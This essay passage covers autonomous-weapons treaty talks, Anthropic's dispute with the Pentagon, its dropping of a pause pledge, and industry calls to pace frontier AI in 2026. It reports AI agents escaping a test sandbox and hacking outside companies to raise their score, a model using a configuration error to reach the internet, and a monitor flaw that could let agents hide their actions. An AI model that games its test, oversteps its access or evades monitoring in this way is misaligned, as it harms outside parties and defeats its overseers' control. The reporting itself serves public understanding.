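Anthropic opposed using the weapons now but did not rule them out permanently. In a statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that today's most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. He also wrote that such weapons might be critical for national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable. His reasoning is close to Arkin's reason for a moratorium.

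The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation during the case.

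The dispute shows that one supplier can do little to restrain a customer that has other suppliers, much as the six robot makers could not stop Ghost Robotics from selling to armies. It also shows a weakness in any refusal based on reliability. Amodei did not say how reliable a system would have to be or who would test it, so the Pentagon could reply that it was the better judge. A company that objected on principle would not need a test, but it would have to give up the business permanently.

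The exception was also narrow. According to IANS, the Washington Post reported that the American military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Many officers may have been working at once, so they may have spent much longer than that on each target. If a person approved each attack, however quickly, this use of the chatbot did not break Anthropic's condition and would not break any treaty on autonomous weapons now under discussion. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, warns that governments may be missing a chance to connect their talks on autonomous weapons with wider discussions of military AI.

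### What the next two years would have to show

A useful test of any draft is whether it would prohibit a weapon that armies may lawfully use today. A ban on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law fails this test, because that law already forbids their use. A ban on weapons that target people would pass, and so would a rule that limits autonomous weapons to attacking tanks, warships and other military objects. Whether the result is a protocol or a set of guidelines will matter little if the experts have neither rule by 2028.

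Governments that expect these weapons to spare civilians could also start providing evidence. In September the American delegation proposed that states voluntarily share how they apply humanitarian law to autonomous weapons. An army could begin with its test results, including how often its software mistook a civilian vehicle for a military one and whether soldiers did better with the same pictures. It would not have to reveal how the software works. Good results would help the case against a total ban more than another working paper could. If these governments all kept their results secret, other states would have good reason to distrust the promise of humane weapons.

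The Pentagon's revised directive will be a quicker test, since the United States can issue it without other countries' consent. If the new version keeps the requirements for testing and senior officials' approval, the American preference for national rules will be more credible. If it relaxes them, there will be weaker safeguards at home and no treaty abroad, and other armies will have an excuse to do the same.

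Finally, the governments that want a treaty have to decide whether to write one without the countries that oppose it. Stop Killer Robots (2026) prepared a briefing on procedures before the conference. Anews reports that the campaign saw the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, as a possible place to negotiate. Panama doubts that another round of expert meetings is worth the cost, and said that if the new mandate resembled the old one, the group should meet for no more than five days a year.

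A treaty written there would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel, but it could still affect what they do if its members refused to sell them parts or to host their autonomous weapons on allied bases. A treaty that included Germany, Japan and South Korea would put far more pressure on the American military than one without them, but Japan and South Korea have so far said they want to stay inside the convention. Their position in 2028 will be better evidence of whether a ban could work than another 163 votes in New York.

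## The same choice for advanced AI: safety research or a slower pace

General AI systems such as Claude and ChatGPT mostly have no body, but their developers face a similar choice. They can work on making the systems behave well, or they can build more powerful ones more slowly. Much of the work on behaviour is called alignment, which means trying to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend.

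The choice became much less theoretical in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could attack computers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on the test.

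### Alignment as a technological fix

An AI system that picks exactly the tenants a landlord wants is well aligned, but it may turn away every family with a disabled child. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls alignment an important way to control risk, but warns against treating it as a complete technical solution, because the effects of an AI system also depend on the society that uses it. On this view, alignment should complement political and social measures. The argument doesn't depend on superhuman machines, since AI systems already influence how people make decisions and distribute resources.

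*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) goes further, arguing that people must first align the economy with human values, because developers in an economy devoted to endless growth would train their systems to pursue growth too. Alvin Weinberg wanted engineers to give society time for slow social change, whereas this argument puts the social change first. That change could take decades, but people must decide much sooner whether an AI agent may use the internet.

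Money may also influence what alignment researchers work on. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes a critic, Dai (2025), who says that because of financial incentives, alignment work "often turns into product development in disguise". A model that follows instructions closely is safer and easier to sell, so a company has more reason to work on that than to study harms to people who aren't its customers. But work done for commercial reasons can still be useful, just as a door sensor makes a lift safer as well as easier to sell.

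Sarewitz and Nelson's conditions for a good technological fix suggest judging the parts of alignment separately. People can easily agree on whether an agent stayed out of computers it had no permission to enter, but less easily on whether a model has good values. Engineers do not yet have a dependable way to achieve even the first. OpenAI admits in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

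Even some of the strongest opponents of AI development think that solving alignment would make it acceptable. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that wants developers to stop all work on AI until alignment is solved. Like Ronald Arkin's moratorium on armed robots, this halt would end when the technology met a standard, and someone would have to certify that it had.

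### What a pause would buy

The best reply to these critics is that other safeguards are hard to apply to a system that doesn't do what its developer wants. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and hacking was already illegal. A court can punish a company afterwards, but only better-behaved agents or stronger barriers could have prevented the attack.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a pause is useful only if developers have a use for the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that slowing down made little sense when people called for it in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Developers can learn far more from today's models about what can go wrong. He thinks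 an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for alignment.

But a pause can also provide time for things other than research. California wants to use its four-year moratorium on talking toys to write better rules. If governments had spent the years since 2023 working out how to check that a company has stopped training, they might have had a method ready by July 2026. Amodei partly accepts this, saying that more time for public deliberation would be good.

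### A company's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, once included a promise to stop under certain conditions. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. If Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment, even if no accident had happened. But Anthropic itself judged whether its safeguards were adequate, and it could rewrite the policy.

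Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when it released version 3.0 of its safety policy on 24 February 2026. The company presented the new version as a way to reinforce what had worked and improve the rest (Anthropic, 2026). Its reason, quoted by Shapero (2026) in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, was that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed increased competition and a lack of effective regulation. According to a Semafor report from the same month, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

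Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with provision for outside review. By July the company had revised it four more times.

Anthropic's reason is good, but it was just as good in 2023, when the company also had competitors. Shapero reports that Anthropic had hoped the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, so the promise seems to have depended on other companies from the start. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders consider the promise broken, and that some now think AI companies' safety promises are worthless. Such promises still have some value, because employees and journalists can hold a company to what it has published. But the company can withdraw a promise just when keeping it would be expensive.

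### Halts after something goes wrong

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 because of what its models had already done. In August it said it had stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two causes, the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as critical. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and monitor more of its models' activity. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

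In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, this time for 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

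The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found other problems when they reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

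OpenAI did use the extra time, but most of what it described was better containment rather than better alignment. The company now believes it should train its most advanced models without live internet access. This is much like running the linen robot only at night, when it may behave no better but has no residents to run into.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. In November, OpenAI cited the model as an example of holding back a release when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

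OpenAI decides when each of these halts begins and ends, though an internal advisory group may review its decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Staff have less room for judgement when the monitoring software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI then expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as critics of armed robots want governments to do. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

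A company can manage a two-week pause without its rivals' agreement, especially when its own software has been attacking other firms, but these pauses don't show that it could stop for a year. Waiting for an incident is also safe only if the first one does little damage. OpenAI may have had the chance to act sooner. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

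### Slowing down together

If all the leading companies slowed down together, none would have to fear that the others would carry on. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of those companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures early on (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and soon more than 1,200 (Fortune, 2026). Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Many signatories build AI systems or work on their safety, so technical work had not stopped them from asking for restraint.

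In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. CNN reported that they had urged the government to slow AI down, but they had not yet said when the tools should be used. OpenAI said in a statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world might need to slow down "at some point in the future".

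By September Amodei wanted companies to slow down immediately. He was worried that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which could make progress too fast for anyone to understand or control. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They will need help from governments, because some of these agreements would be legally difficult.
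3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. It would set "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would pace the most advanced systems. In his description, the evaluators check, report and advise, so a company or a government would still have to decide to stop.

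He still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. This is another conditional promise, looser than the one Anthropic withdrew in February because it includes no threshold or test.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is currently winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could suit a company that is already ahead, which is a good reason for a public body to set the limits. Amodei's call for legislation partly addresses this.

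Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asks for too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, from December, he complains that Amodei merely asserts that careful work can make the risks very small. He also argues that Anthropic, by racing to build more powerful systems, encourages its competitors to do the same.

China's participation is doubtful. Amodei wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development.

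### The case for carrying on, and the White House accord

President Trump rejects a slowdown because he sees AI as a race with China. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that he said on 29 September, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and added that there would probably be no second place. If he is right, an American pause could let China win. But his argument assumes that the winner would control what it built, and in July OpenAI could not control its own test agents.

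ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and had cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. If every company holds back models that aren't ready, the industry may not need a common limit. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that this can work. But this approach depends on every company testing its models honestly and accepting the delay when the results are bad.

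On the day of Trump's remark about winning, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and commits each company to four kinds of oversight:

- **Controls:** the company monitors what its models can do and whether they are aligned, and ensures that they don't hack other systems.
- **Internal checks:** a team inside the company makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
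- **Outside checks:** an independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
- **The board:** an independent committee of directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord relies on better controls rather than limits. It doesn't restrict how powerful a model a company may train, or how quickly, and it doesn't specify when a company must stop. If an auditor found that the controls were failing, the directors would have to get them repaired, but training could continue in the meantime.

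Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. A company can therefore apparently choose its own examiner, whereas European law requires outside certification for some kinds of machinery.

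Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole here and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is important even though her company sells accredited audits of AI systems and so would profit from stricter rules.

The people who welcomed the accord disagreed about what it had achieved. Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as completing the task, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The text says it may eventually make sense to turn these commitments into law.

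In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That would be early February 2027.

### Where the comparison with robots holds and fails

As with robots, a company can restrain itself but not its competitors. Anthropic gave this as its reason for dropping its promise. This happened a few days later, when OpenAI signed its own agreement during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The companies also judge their own systems, as armies approve their own weapons.

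But a linen robot can't hurt a resident while it is still in the workshop, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked other companies during a test, before their release. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have protected Hugging Face. For the most capable AI systems, restraint has to cover training and testing as well as release, and outsiders can see much less of those earlier stages.

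Unlike linen robots, AI systems may increasingly build their own successors. If they do, governments may have less time to react to each new version than to the one before. Governments would then need to do what the employees' letter recommends and agree on a way to slow development before they knew whether they would have to use it.

The harm from waiting is also much harder to estimate for advanced AI than for driverless cars. Waymo and its critics can argue over crash rates from millions of miles of driving. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nobody has the data to calculate the probability of either, so a model like RAND's would mostly reflect the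 guesses people put into it.

The case against machine ethics is weaker when applied to alignment. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could argue that a care robot needs sensors and guards instead of morals because people can decide in advance what it will do and where. But companies sell general AI systems because these systems can do work that nobody specified in advance. Cutting off an AI system's internet access makes sense during training, but many customers want an agent that can use the internet. Their safety then depends much more on how the agent behaves.
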